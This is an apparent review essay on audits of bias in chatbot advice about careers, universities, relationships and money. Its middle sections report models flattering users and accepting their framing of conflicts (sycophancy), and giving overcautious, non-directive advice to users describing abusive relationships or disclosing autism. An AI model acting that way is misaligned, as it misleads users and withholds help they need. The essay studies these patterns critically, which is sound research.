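A model can recommend engineering to girls and boys equally often and still treat them differently, and an audit that only counts recommendations would miss the difference. Suppose a 17-year-old girl with top marks in mathematics and biology asks a chatbot whether she should study engineering. It replies that she would be a pioneer, that the field needs more women like her, and that she should prepare to be one of very few. It also recommends that she find a mentor and build up her resilience. The same chatbot tells a boy with the same marks that engineering would suit him and which subjects he needs.

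LLYC reports that young women interested in STEM got answers up to 1,000 characters longer than other users, which it attributes to added warnings and advice about resilience. About one in ten supportive replies to women also presented them as pioneers or role models. One told a female STEM student that her talent was needed and that she was a trailblazer.

The evidence for this is weaker than for the career recommendations. "Up to" gives the largest difference, not the average, and LLYC does not specify whether the shorter answers went to young men interested in STEM or to everyone else. The female STEM student also seems to be one of the profiles without a male equivalent, since none of the male profiles LLYC lists behind its figures is a student. LLYC argues that such answers create a psychological barrier by making young women feel they don't belong. This is plausible, but LLYC analysed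 only the models' text, not how young women reacted to it.

Warnings about the difficulties women face in engineering can help girls who are considering it. Women are a minority in many engineering courses, and some face hostility there. A girl who knows this in advance can look for a course with a better record or apply for a scholarship for women. A model that never mentioned these difficulties could leave her less prepared, and its answer would be biased by omission.

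But she asked whether engineering suited her, not what it is like to be a woman in engineering. If half the answer is about obstacles, she learns less than the boy about the work itself. The warning may also be wrong for the course she has in mind, since in the United States women are far more common in biomedical engineering than in mechanical engineering. Praise can also be a burden, because a girl who likes designing medical devices may not want to represent her whole gender, and calling her a pioneer implies that girls like her are unusual.

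Researchers could separate useful information from stereotyping with four versions of the question, in which a girl and a boy each ask about engineering and about nursing. Men are a small minority in nursing, so if a model's warnings depend on the user being in a minority, the boy should get a warning about nursing similar to the one the girl gets about engineering. If only the girl gets a warning, it depends on her gender instead. The researchers would also need to record which occupation the model recommends, what share of each answer concerns obstacles, and whether the obstacles come before or after the entry requirements.

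A good answer would probably give both teenagers the same information first, then briefly mention any scholarship or network open only to the girl. It would also leave out the praise for being unusual, which doesn't help her learn about engineering. She could ask for more about the scholarships or networks if she wanted it.

### Language, background and the choice of university

Many teenagers also use chatbots to choose a university. The Digital Wellness Lab (2026), a research group at Boston Children's Hospital, found that more than 30% of teenagers in the United States and Brazil frequently seek AI advice on topics such as college planning and health. In both countries, 59% found AI's advice helpful for making informed decisions. More than half of teenagers also consulted parents or peers about the same topics. In China, according to Dai and colleagues' preprint, the education ministry's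 information service for university applicants has added AI assistants that help students narrow their choice of major.

The language of the question can matter as much as the student's gender. Due and colleagues found fewer STEM suggestions overall in Danish, Catalan and Hindi than in English. In Dai and colleagues' study, the odds ratio for recommending high-empathy majors to a student of unknown gender was 14 in English and 2.1 in Chinese. A bilingual teenager could therefore get noticeably different advice by switching languages. Some of this variation may reflect real differences between countries. The answers LLYC collected also differed by country, but without significance tests it is unclear how much of that variation was due to chance.

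Due, Dai, LLYC and their colleagues did not vary ethnicity, family income or disability, all of which could affect advice about universities. Advice about universities is in some ways easier to audit than career advice, because every university has an admission rate, a price and a distance from the student's home. A researcher could give two students the same marks, budget and home town, change one cue, and compare the averages for the universities recommended to each.

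Kantharuban and colleagues give the example of a student who mentions volunteering for an organisation that mainly serves Black communities. A model might recommend several historically Black colleges to her and none to a student who volunteered elsewhere. Those colleges may be excellent choices, but she did not ask for them, and each one takes the place of another university on her list. If her list were also less selective overall, she might never apply to universities that her marks would get her into. Her choice of college could also affect later advice, since one model in Geiger and colleagues' salary audit suggested lower pay to graduates of historically Black colleges.

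Bias based on income is harder to judge, because income should affect the answer when a student mentions it. A student who writes that her parents can't pay much needs a list with affordable options, but the model would be stereotyping if it concluded that she should also aim lower academically. In the United States, aiming lower could also cost her money, because some of the most selective universities charge students from poor families little or nothing, while a less selective one with a lower advertised price may offer her less aid. A fair test would compare what each student would pay after aid and check whether the answer mentions financial aid.

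The same distinction applies to disability. A student who uses a wheelchair and wants to study chemistry may need to know which campuses have accessible laboratories, and a model that left this out would give poor advice. But if the model suggested history instead, it would be making an assumption about what she can do. To tell these cases apart, an audit would have to record separately whether the model changed the subject, the university or only the practical information.

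## Advice on relationships and personal conflicts

A language model giving relationship advice has only the user's side of the story. If a 17-year-old admits to reading a partner's private messages and asks what to do, the chatbot may call this a breach of trust or explain it as a sign of insecurity. It may suggest an apology, a conversation about limits or a break-up, and it may spend most of the answer on comfort or on instructions. Any of these can change with the user's gender. Recent audits have mostly found that models are harsher towards men, so biased advice does not always work against women.

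### Who gets the blame

Si, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harsher on Male?*, tested how ten models respond to users who have behaved badly. They had language models draft scenarios without mentioning anyone's gender, discarded drafts with hidden gender cues, and made two versions of each of the remaining 1,298. Some scenarios are conflicts within couples, where the user has, for example, spent shared money or listened to the partner's private recordings. One version of these begins "I am a woman" and refers to a boyfriend, while the other begins "I am a man" and refers to a girlfriend. In public conflicts, such as taking credit for a colleague's work, only the user's gender changes.

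Gemini 3 Pro then scored the wording of every answer. One score, from 0% to 100%, measured how far the answer put all the responsibility on the user.

| Model | Couples: man | Couples: woman | Public: man | Public: woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 77% | 39% | 71% | 68% |
| Qwen3 | 71% | 39% | 64% | 55% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88% | 63% | 80% | 70% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 85% | 61% | 71% | 66% |
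| GPT-5.4 | 90% | 68% | 78% | 76% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89% | 67% | 61% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 67% | 62% | 51% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 56% | 37% | 52% | 47% |
| Qwen3.5 | 88% | 70% | 67% | 62% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 96% | 88% | 84% | 83% |

All ten models blamed men more than women in both settings, by an average of 23 percentage points in couples' conflicts and 6 in public ones. In couples' conflicts, answers to men also contained 3.3 more punitive words on average, and the share of the answer that expressed empathy for the user was 9 percentage points higher for women. Kimi blamed nearly everyone, which is the main reason its gap was small.

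The scores seem trustworthy. When GPT-5.4 replaced Gemini as the judge, the gap went in the same direction in 97.5% of 120 comparisons. Three people who did not know the user's gender also compared 200 pairs of answers, and their majority view matched the model judge's in 76% to 83% of cases, depending on the measure.

The cause of the harshness is less clear, because in couples' conflicts the partner's gender changes along with the user's. A harsh answer to a man may reflect a bias in favor of his girlfriend rather than a bias against him. The gap is much smaller in public conflicts, where the other person's gender is not stated. This is consistent with that explanation, though those conflicts also involve different misconduct. Testing same-sex couples would help separate the two effects, but Si and colleagues tested only mixed-sex couples.

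### Does bias always disadvantage women?

Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, asked ten models whether it would be acceptable to abuse a woman to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, and asked the same question about a man. The models answered each version 50 times on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Six gave significantly higher ratings to abusing a man. GPT-5.5 averaged 6.10 for a man and 1.04 for a woman, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 7.00 and 1.48. For Claude Fable 5, the difference was only 0.27 points.

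Of the other four models, Mistral Small 4 showed a significant gap only when the question was about torture. The remaining three showed no gender bias on this question. Llama 4 Scout and Microsoft Copilot always strongly disagreed, while DeepSeek V4 Flash always strongly agreed.

Gender bias varied more between models in a second test, in which they had to imagine who had written childish sentences about dolls, action figures and similar things. Two models assigned stereotypically masculine sentences to girls more readily than feminine ones to boys. Three did the reverse, and five showed no significant difference. Neither test involves advice, and the nuclear apocalypse in the first is very different from a quarrel between teenagers. But the results show that a bias in one company's model can be absent or reversed in another's.

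Studies closer to everyday conflict also tend to find that models favour women. In *Gender Bias in Decision-Making with Large Language Models*, Levy, Adler and colleagues (2024) asked earlier models to take sides in relationship disagreements. The models favoured women most, then people with gender-neutral names, then men. In *Gender Bias in LLMs* (2026), researchers gave four models a Czech divorce case and asked how the parents should divide time with their child. Some models, most clearly Claude Haiku 4.5, tended to give the mother more time under comparable conditions. The researchers call this evidence preliminary.

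Overcorrection is one possible explanation. Developers have tried to stop models from disparaging women, which may have made the models more lenient towards women in general, much as some models slightly favour women in hiring tests. Si and colleagues found some support for this in small Qwen3 models of the same size. The blame gap in couples' conflicts was 7.5 points without post-training, 25.6 in a post-trained version and 38.4 in a version trained to reason at length. However, the model without post-training rarely blamed anyone fully, which limited how large the gap could be. Levy and colleagues found that safety guardrails could reduce the bias, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that safety measures caused it.

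The models may instead have learned the pattern from people. Bolzoni and Capraro cite experiments in which participants were more willing to sacrifice a man than a woman and punished women less harshly. The belief that men are dangerous and women need protection is a traditional stereotype, so a model that repeats it isn't overcorrecting. The same belief could explain LLYC's finding that models described young women as fragile.

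Models might also blame men more because physical danger is greater when a man mistreats a woman. That could justify some difference in cases of violence, but Si and colleagues found a larger blame gap for invasions of privacy (26 points) than for minor violence (19 points). Physical danger can hardly explain why a man should get more blame for reading his girlfriend's messages than a woman for reading her boyfriend's.

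It is also doubtful that leniency helps the women who receive it. A girl who is told that she read her boyfriend's messages because she felt insecure may feel better, but she may also do it again. Her boyfriend, who never saw the conversation, is harmed too. A boy who gets a lecture may stop, or he may not ask for advice again. Si and colleagues measured only the wording of the answers, so their results don't show which is more likely.

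### Taking the user's side

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users or approve of what they did, is a particular problem in advice on personal conflicts because the other person isn't there to object. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) introduced ELEPHANT, a method for measuring it. They gave 3,027 personal questions to eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and compared the answers with ones people had written.

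| What the answer did | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Reassured the user or expressed empathy without criticism | 76% | 22% |
| Used hedged or indirect language | 87% | 20% |
| Suggested only ways to cope or think differently, not ways to change the situation | 53% | 17% |
| Accepted the user's view of what the problem was | 90% | 60% |

When users asked about romantic relationships, the models were especially likely to reassure them and to suggest nothing that would change the situation. Training may encourage some of this. Cheng and colleagues examined collections of rated answers that developers use for post-training, and found that the preferred answers to personal questions contained more reassurance and more indirect language than the rejected ones.

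The researchers tested how the models judge blame using 4,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Commenters had blamed the writer in half of the posts and cleared the writer in the other half, with the top comment taken as the verdict. On average, the models cleared about 42% of the writers whom commenters had blamed.

They also wrongly blamed about a quarter of the writers whom the forum had cleared. Gemini 1.5 Flash looked the least sycophantic when it had to give a one-word verdict, because it wrongly cleared only 18% of writers, but it wrongly blamed 47%. Asking a chatbot for blunt advice may also just make it harsher. When the researchers added a request for direct advice "even if critical", the share of writers Llama 4 Scout wrongly cleared fell from 34% to 8%, but the share it wrongly blamed rose from 38% to 77%.

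The errors also varied with the word a writer used for their partner. Among writers whom the forum had blamed, the models were more likely than average to blame those who mentioned a wife or girlfriend, and more likely to clear those who mentioned a husband or boyfriend. This agrees with the results of Si and colleagues, but it is weaker evidence because the posts were real and described different behaviour. According to Cheng and colleagues, the forum's verdicts showed the same tendency, and the models exaggerated it. The words also indicate only the partner's gender, so a man who mentions his boyfriend is grouped with a woman who mentions hers.

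Sycophancy can do harm even when it favours neither gender. A girl and her boyfriend might each describe a quarrel to a chatbot and be told that their own reaction was understandable. A paired-prompt audit would show no disparity, but the advice would make both of them less likely to apologise.

### When the same caution harms everyone

Excessive caution can also harm both women and men. In *Recognition Without Authorization*, Van Nuenen (2026) compared the advice of four small models with the top-voted comments on 11,565 posts from Reddit's relationship advice forum. He counted words such as "leave" and "break up" against words such as "stay" and "communicate" to calculate the share that favoured leaving. He separately examined 153 posts on which at least 70% of the comments leaned towards leaving, typically because the post described abuse, infidelity or a threat to someone's safety.

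| Source of advice | All posts | The 153 clearest posts |
|---|---|---|
| Top Reddit comment | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.20 | 0.34 |

The models often identified the problem, using terms such as "toxic" and "gaslighting" about as often as the commenters did, but they were much less likely to tell the user to act. In one post, a woman wrote that her husband monitored her phone, criticised her friendships and timed her trips to the grocery shop. The top commenter called this controlling behaviour and advised her to plan her exit. GPT-4.1 nano suggested an open conversation about boundaries and perhaps couples counselling.

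That advice might suit a couple who argue about chores. But an open conversation could warn a controlling husband that his wife is thinking of leaving, and counselling depends on her being able to speak freely in front of him. Leaving suddenly can also be dangerous, because violence may escalate when a victim tries to go. A better answer would describe the behaviour as controlling, tell her that she is free to leave, and help her contact a domestic violence service to plan how to leave safely.

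Van Nuenen argues that the models have a ceiling on how directive they will be, however clear the situation is. His figures fit a general reluctance better than a fixed ceiling. The models' average rose from about 0.30 on all posts to 0.46 on the clearest ones, roughly the same proportional increase as in the Reddit comments. The gap between the models and the comments on the clearest posts is also partly due to his selecting posts on which people had recommended leaving. Stronger evidence comes from 891 posts that all four models classified as involving harm. Even on these, the models averaged 0.39, compared with 0.64 for the top comments.

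Word counts are a rough measure of advice. For example, a recommendation to call a helpline would count neither for leaving nor for staying. Reddit is not a fully reliable benchmark either, as van Nuenen stresses. Its voting system rewards blunt verdicts from strangers who have heard only one side and will never learn what happened next. The four models were inexpensive, and larger ones might advise differently.

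Audits of bias would miss a harm that affects women and men at the same rate. Suppose 40 of every 100 users in abusive relationships read in a model's advice that they could leave, and the figure is the same for women and men. The odds ratio is 1 and the model passes the audit, but the other 60 never read that leaving is an option. If most users in abusive relationships are women, most of the people harmed will be women too.

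*Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection* (2026) tested whether four commercial models could recognise partner violence in 475 posts. The results suggest that the models may need stronger evidence to recognise a male victim when his partner is a woman. A boy whose girlfriend hits him could therefore get advice from a model that is slow to recognise the abuse as well as slow to suggest leaving.

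### Users who disclose autism, sexuality or religion

Some users mention a disability because they want advice that takes it into account. *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (Wohn, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) examined how telling a model "I am autistic" affects its advice. The study used 345,000 answers from six models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, to questions that offered two choices, such as going to a party or staying home. Each choice related to one of 12 common stereotypes about autistic people.

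The models steered autistic users away from social situations. On average, they were 2.4 times as likely to advise declining an invitation when the user disclosed autism. Claude 3.5 Haiku advised declining in 74.4% of answers when the user disclosed autism, compared with 15.5% when the user didn't mention it. Five of the six models also changed their advice significantly on whether to go on a date, generally towards staying home. Five changed it significantly on whether to confront someone, generally towards letting the matter go.

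To check whether the models were treating autistic users as if they had the stereotyped traits, the researchers also had users claim each trait directly, for example by saying they were introverted. The advice on invitations often shifted in the same scenarios for autistic users and for users who claimed the trait. The advice on dating followed the stereotype less closely, which suggests that the models were not simply assuming that autistic people have no interest in romance. They may have been more cautious with anyone they treated as vulnerable.

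Wohn and colleagues then showed examples to 11 autistic adults aged 22 to 65, who disagreed about whether this was bias. One was furious that a model had discouraged a user from asking someone out. Another welcomed cautious advice because being pushed into things could lead to burnout. Most said they would still disclose their autism when asking for personal advice, but several recommended describing specific traits or needs instead of just giving the label. For example, if a 16-year-old writes that loud parties exhaust her but that she wants to make friends, a model can tailor its advice by suggesting a smaller gathering. "I am autistic" doesn't specify what she finds hard or what she wants.

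There is less direct evidence about sexual orientation. *I had nobody to turn to* (Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 73 adults, 60 of them LGBTQ+, about using chatbots for advice on health and relationships. Some LGBTQ+ participants thought chatbots might be less biased than the people they knew offline. Even so, LGBTQ+ participants were about 10 percentage points less likely than the others to have used a chatbot in a given relationship scenario. The 95% interval is wide (0.4 to 21.7 points), partly because the comparison group had only 13 people.

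The survey measured how people use chatbots and did not test whether the advice differs between users. Hobbs and colleagues cite earlier research in which models gave stereotyped answers or treated heterosexuality as the norm, but that research doesn't show whether a boy with a boyfriend gets worse advice about jealousy than a girl with a boyfriend. The question matters most for teenagers who haven't come out to their families and have few other people to ask.

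Religion is a larger gap. Si, Cheng, van Nuenen and their colleagues did not compare users of different faiths. A useful audit could have users of several religions, and users with none, ask for advice about parents who disapprove of a partner. It could then check whether the model assumes that religious users want to obey their parents.

### Language and cultural personas

The language of a question can change advice on relationships as well as careers. In *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, Won and Hu (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 600 English questions from an online forum about interpersonal skills. In one condition, the models read and answered the questions in one of 12 other languages, such as Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In another, the models answered in English while playing a native speaker of that language.

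The models also had to choose between three kinds of action: confrontation (raising the problem directly), disengagement (avoiding the other person), and redirection (something in between, such as reframing the issue or finding a mediator).

| How the model answered | Confrontation | Redirection | Disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, no persona | 34.1% | 52.0% | 13.9% |
| Another language | 28.8% | 57.6% | 13.5% |
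| English, as a native speaker of another language | 32.3% | 53.4% | 14.3% |

The differences are modest, but they persisted when Won and Hu kept only the best translations. The written advice also differed, with models playing a native speaker using warmer words but giving less concrete help with planning what to say. A teenager could therefore get gentler advice about a friend by asking in Korean than by asking in English, and an English answer from a model playing a Korean speaker would not reliably reproduce that advice.

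As Won and Hu point out, these differences don't show how Korean speakers handle conflict. They could reflect the training text, translation or a stereotype about a culture. A persona such as "native Korean speaker" also ignores age, class and region, so the gentler answer is not necessarily the culturally correct one for a particular teenager.

### What carries over to first relationships

These studies provide little direct evidence about teenagers. Cheng and colleagues and van Nuenen relied largely on posts from general forums, where most writers are adults, and did not report separate results for teenagers. A quarter of Won and Hu's questions came from a work category. The users in Si and colleagues' experiment called themselves men and women, and a model might be more protective towards a 15-year-old boy than a man. ChatGPT's extra protections for minors could also change the answers.

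Teenagers' situations also differ from adults'. A 15-year-old who leaves her boyfriend has no shared lease or bank account, but she may sit next to him in class the next morning. A sensible answer might involve a parent or a teacher, which would be odd advice for a 35-year-old. The partner's age can also raise legal questions that don't come up between adults. Van Nuenen's figures therefore can't show how often a model should tell a teenager to leave.

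A model's tendency to accept the user's view of the problem may matter more in a teenager's first relationship, because the teenager has no earlier one to compare it with. If a girl asks how to stop her boyfriend getting upset when she turns off location sharing, a model that accepts her framing will suggest ways to reassure him. She may need to hear that she doesn't owe him her location, even though she didn't ask about that.

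## Advice on saving, investing and debt

In most audits of financial advice, models suggest more cautious investments to women than to men, although the gaps are usually small and some models show none. A dataset of advice for invented Indian users contains much larger gaps, but mainly among the older users.

### How cautious advice adds up

When someone asks where to put $1,000, a model has to assume how large a loss they can accept for the chance of a higher gain (their risk tolerance). That assumption affects how much of the money the model recommends putting in stocks (shares in companies). Stocks tend to grow faster than savings accounts or bonds (loans to governments and companies), but they can lose much of their value in a bad year.

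A model can also suggest simpler financial products to some users than to others. It may tell one user only about savings accounts and another about index funds, which spread money across hundreds of companies. It might also encourage one user to earn more and another to spend less, much as it may suggest different salary targets.

Suppose two 20-year-olds each save $1,000 at the end of every year until they are 60. A chatbot advises one to keep 80% of the money in stocks and the other to keep 60%, with the rest in bonds. Assume that stocks return 5% a year after inflation and bonds 1%, that these returns never vary, and that both people follow the advice throughout. Their yearly returns are

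0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 1% = 4.2%

0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 1% = 3.4%.

With a yearly return of r, savings at 60 come to $1,000 × ((1 + r)⁴⁰ − 1) / r. Both people put in $40,000, but the first has about $99,600 and the second, more cautious saver has about $82,600, or 17% less.

Smaller differences cost much less. If the chatbot had recommended 78.2% in stocks instead of 80%, the shortfall at 60 would be about $1,700, or 1.7%. Real returns vary from year to year, so the cautious saver gets some protection in exchange for lower expected growth. If stocks crashed just before both savers turned 60, she might have more money than the other.

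### Gaps in the recommended share of stocks

The 1.8-point difference in that last example is the average gap between advice to women and men in Foltyn and Olsson's *The Worth of a “Wo”* (2026). They sent 33 models from five companies prompts that were identical except for the word "man" or "woman". The gap appeared across companies and in both older and newer models. It shrank when prompts gave more information about the investor but did not disappear.

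Women and men may also ask about money differently. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of how people ask from the model's response to their stated gender. They had about 950 US adults write requests for advice on spending and investing, and kept the 83% of requests that did not reveal the writer's gender. They then added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random and sent the requests to GPT-5.2. The female label lowered the share that the model recommended putting in diversified stock funds by 0.54 percentage points. The recommended share was another 0.96 points lower when a woman had written the request, whichever label it carried.

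According to an article from Stanford's business school, women more often used words such as "family", "grocery" and "loan", and the model responded by recommending safer assets and a buffer for household expenses. Men more often wrote "portfolio" or "crypto" and got more aggressive investment advice.

Choukhmane and colleagues also simulated people who started work at 22 with no savings and followed GPT-5.2's advice every year. Average wealth at 60 was $60,000 (4.1%) lower when the simulation used women's original requests than when it used men's. It was $100,000 (5.7%) lower with requests from people who had not recently used AI for financial advice than with requests from those who had. This second gap could be relevant to young users, who are often new to investing, but the study did not test it separately for them.

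Even so, the advice would probably improve most people's finances. Nearly all the simulated people had more than $10,000 in savings by 30, while many of the real respondents, at all ages, had saved little. The gender label also had a small effect compared with chance variation. When the researchers sent the same request five times, the standard deviation of the recommended share of stocks was typically 6.5 percentage points, about 12 times the effect of the gender label.

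Some newer models do not recommend safer investments to women than to men. *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026) tested GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 on 1,000 investor profiles, five times each. The models chose between portfolios with 30%, 60% and 90% in stocks. The investor's stated risk tolerance and the number of years before they needed the money had by far the largest effects on the choice. Gender made no detectable difference to the GPT or Gemini recommendations. Claude chose slightly riskier portfolios for women (odds ratio 1.44), which runs against the stereotype and could be an overcorrection. The portfolios were 30 percentage points apart in their share of stocks, so the test could easily have missed gaps of one or two points.

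The results for ethnicity are also mixed. In the same study, Gemini was somewhat more cautious with investors who were not white, though the evidence for this effect is borderline. For example, it had an estimated 37% chance of recommending the riskiest portfolio to a 45-year-old man with a high income if he was white, and 27% to 29% if he was Black, Hispanic or Asian. The other two models showed no detectable effect of ethnicity. Choukhmane and colleagues found that changing "I am White" to "I am Black" or "I am Asian" had almost no effect on GPT-5.2's advice. They caution that safeguards may catch such explicit statements but miss subtler cues, such as names or dialect.

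In a study of seven free chatbots in August 2025, DeepSeek recommended that a Black man's household hold 75% of its investments in bonds, compared with 30% for households led by a white man or a white woman, according to Quartz (2026). The households were otherwise identical, and the investor was a 30-year-old parent with a low risk tolerance, according to the University of Georgia's *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* Neither account mentions how often the researchers repeated each request, so the 75% could be a single unusual answer.

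### The Indian dataset

Mahajan (2026), in *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset*, covers more kinds of user than any of these audits, but only one model. It contains 31,734 answers from GPT-4o to invented Indian users who all made the same request for financial advice. Mahajan combined the users' characteristics in every possible way, which produced three sets of profiles:

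- The gender set has 1,404 profiles, which vary gender, education, employment, rural or urban home and age, from 18 to 70.
- The caste set has 7,020 profiles. It adds caste, using the official categories General, Other Backward Classes, Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes.
- The district set has 23,310 profiles from 777 districts. It varies gender, education and employment, but every user is 25.

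Some profiles left out a characteristic such as caste or employment, to show the model's default assumptions. No profile included a salary or bank balance. GPT-4o estimated each user's wealth, monthly income and savings before and after the advice. Mahajan also added the three amounts together as "total resources", a rough measure because savings are normally part of wealth and income is an amount per month.

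The table shows how much higher the model's estimates after the advice were for men than for women. A negative figure means the estimate was higher for women.

| Profiles | Monthly income | Savings | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender set, all ages | 24.5% | 45.0% | 49.7% |
| Caste set, all ages | 24.9% | 51.4% | 52.4% |
| Caste set, age 18 | 3.6% | −1.7% | −4.1% |
| Caste set, age 25 | 12.2% | −3.3% | −0.1% |
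| Caste set, age 30 | 17.7% | −10.7% | 0.8% |
| Caste set, age 70 | 28.0% | 67.6% | 76.0% |
| District set, age 25 | 19.4% | −0.6% | 5.2% |

The large overall gaps in savings and wealth come from older users. At 18 and 25, savings and wealth in the caste set were close to equal or slightly higher for women, and at 30 women's savings were significantly higher. The gap is also smaller at the median than on average. In the gender set, median savings after the advice were 15,000 rupees for both women and men.

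Mahajan concludes that naming a district sharply reduces the gender gap, but age is a better explanation. Everyone in the district set is 25, and 25-year-olds in the other two sets also show almost no gap in wealth. One summary table in the paper gives a much lower average wealth for women in the district set, which would make the gap about 44%. That average is inconsistent with the paper's average for 25-year-olds in the set, so it is probably an error.

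Income is the main exception for young users. In all three sets, the model's income estimates for 25-year-old men and women differed by less than 8% before the advice. After it, the men's estimated incomes were 12% to 19% higher than the women's. In the model's estimates, the advice apparently raised young men's earnings more.

Caste also made a large difference. Compared with users in the General category, estimated total resources after the advice were about 73,000 rupees lower for Other Backward Classes, 114,000 lower for Scheduled Castes and 113,000 lower for Scheduled Tribes. Users who stated no caste got much the same estimates as those in the General category, so the model's default user seems to resemble a relatively privileged one. In the gender set, men's total resources exceeded women's by 254,000 rupees among employed users and by 58,000 rupees among unemployed users.

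### Why projected wealth is not an outcome

GPT-4o estimated these amounts for fictional people. Nobody followed the advice, so the dataset cannot show that it made any woman poorer. In the gender set, men's estimated total resources after the advice were 123,300 rupees higher than women's, but 99,300 rupees of that gap was already there before the advice. The estimated percentage increase in total resources was larger for women (59%) than for men (46%).

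Mahajan checked the estimates against data on digital payments, night-time lighting and economic output. Their correlation with output per person in each state was above 0.8, which indicates that the model ranks richer and poorer states fairly well but doesn't confirm any of the amounts. Even accurate amounts wouldn't settle whether the advice was biased. If older Indian men own more than older women on average, a model could estimate this correctly and still give both equally good advice.

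The text of the advice is better evidence of bias. In the district set, 43% of answers to men contained words for risky assets, such as "stock" or "crypto", compared with 34% of answers to women. Words about family, such as "husband", "parents" and "household", appeared in 9% of answers to women and 2% of answers to men. In one example, the model advised a man to save at least 10% of his monthly income and a woman to save a small amount regularly, even if only 100 rupees. In another, it told a man to learn in-demand skills such as coding, and a woman to focus on basic literacy, numeracy and digital skills.

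A language model acting as a judge labelled well over 90% of the answer pairs in the gender and district sets as biased. That rate is hard to interpret because each profile got only one answer and some of the differences were probably due to chance.

Caste affected the text too. Government schemes appeared in 34% of answers to users in the General category and 74% of answers to users from Scheduled Tribes. Some of this difference may be useful tailoring, since India reserves certain schemes for disadvantaged groups. It would be a problem if they replaced investment advice, but 96% of answers to users from Scheduled Tribes still mentioned some kind of investment or deposit.

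### Debt, insurance and emergency savings

Researchers have tested advice on debt much less than advice on investments. In Mahajan's district set, words about credit and debt appeared in 20% of answers to women and 11% of answers to men. The word list includes both "loan" and "repayment", so these figures don't show whether the model was encouraging women to borrow or to pay off debts.

*Implicit bias in LLMs* (Etgar, Oestreicher-Singer and Yahav, 2024) is an older study but gives a clearer picture. It tested GPT-4 with 2,400 financial requests from users with stereotypically male or female occupations. One of the researchers told CTech, an Israeli technology news site, that GPT-4 often suggested that users in female-coded occupations pay off debts first, buy insurance or consult a professional, but rarely suggested this to users in male-coded ones. The model offered alternative investments,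 which carry more risk, to 20% of presumed women and 44% of presumed men. However, occupation is an imperfect cue for gender because it also indicates pay and job security, which should affect the advice.

The Indian data show the opposite pattern on insurance. In the caste set, 29% of answers to men mentioned it, compared with 23% of answers to women. In the district set, about 2% of answers to 25-year-olds of either sex mentioned it.

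The University of Georgia reports that ChatGPT, Copilot and DeepSeek recommended larger emergency funds to women and African Americans than to white men. Swarn Chatterjee, who worked on the study, suggests that the larger figures for minority men may reflect an assumption that they would need longer to find a new job. A larger fund would help during a long job search but leave less money to invest. As with salaries, recommendations also varied between models, from $19,500 to $37,500 across the seven chatbots.

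Human advisers can also be biased. *Gender differences in financial advice* analyses about 27,000 real meetings and finds that advisers recommended funds with higher fees to women than to men, even at the same level of risk. A chatbot could recommend the same share of stocks to everyone and still steer women towards funds with higher fees, so audits should also record what the suggested products cost.

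### When different advice is justified

How soon people need their money is often the best reason to give them different advice. A 20-year-old who needs money for a rental deposit next year, whether a man or a woman, should probably keep it in a savings account, because stocks could fall just before the deposit is due. A 20-year-old of either sex who is saving for retirement has decades to recover from a market fall and can hold far more in stocks.

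Income and debt matter too. Someone whose pay changes every month needs a larger emergency fund than someone with a steady salary. A person who owes $1,000 on a credit card at 20% interest saves about $200 a year by paying it off, while putting the same money in stocks would earn an expected $50 at the 5% return assumed earlier. Telling that person to delay investing is good advice, but a model shouldn't assume a young woman has such a debt when she hasn't mentioned one.

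When a user has not stated their risk tolerance, a model might infer it from their gender. Choukhmane and colleagues consider this a possible reason for the label's effect in their experiment. As with career advice, the model would learn more by asking a question, such as how the user would react if their savings fell by a third.

Differences in advice that come from how a question is worded are harder to judge. A woman who asks about groceries and a loan should get advice about both. But a 19-year-old may ask only about savings accounts because she has never heard of index funds. If she is saving for the long term, a good answer would also explain index funds and their risks, then let her choose.

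There is little evidence on how models handle such questions from young people. *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* used no investors younger than 28, and the investor in the seven-chatbot study was 30. Mahajan included users as young as 18 but tested a model that is now old. None of these audits tested the advice given to a student deciding how much to borrow or to a 16-year-old with a first wage.

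## How young people use the advice and whether it changes their choices

Audits measure what models write but not how readers use it. Biased career advice from a model can affect a young person's life only if they ask for advice, take the answer seriously and choose differently as a result. Large surveys cover how many young people ask and, less thoroughly, how much they trust the answers. There is much less evidence on whether the answers change people's choices, and most of it comes from adults.

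### How many young people ask

UNICEF (2026) estimated in June that at least 20 million children in 10 countries, including Brazil, Mexico, Pakistan and Serbia, had used AI, and that more than 2 million turned to it for advice about things that worried them. *Snapshot of AI Usage and Concerns Among Children and Parents* (2026), a brief from UNICEF's research office, Innocenti, reports surveys of about 1,000 internet users aged 12 to 17 in each country, which UNICEF and the polling company Ipsos finished in early 2025. On average, 33% of those aged 12 to 14 and 44% of those aged 15 to 17 had used AI, with almost no difference between girls and boys. Homework was the most common use. Only 11% of the children who used AI asked it about their worries, although the figure reached 21% in one country.

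The online safety organisation Internet Matters surveyed 1,000 children aged 9 to 17 in Britain for *Me, myself and AI* (2025). Of these, 64% had used a chatbot, and 23% of those users had asked one for advice. In focus groups, teenagers described asking how to word a message to a friend, cope with exams and wear their hair to school.

Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues (2026) found a far lower figure in *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support*. They analysed answers from 24,132 students at schools and colleges in England, collected between February and May 2025. Of these students, 662 (2.7%) had used AI for mental health support in the past year.

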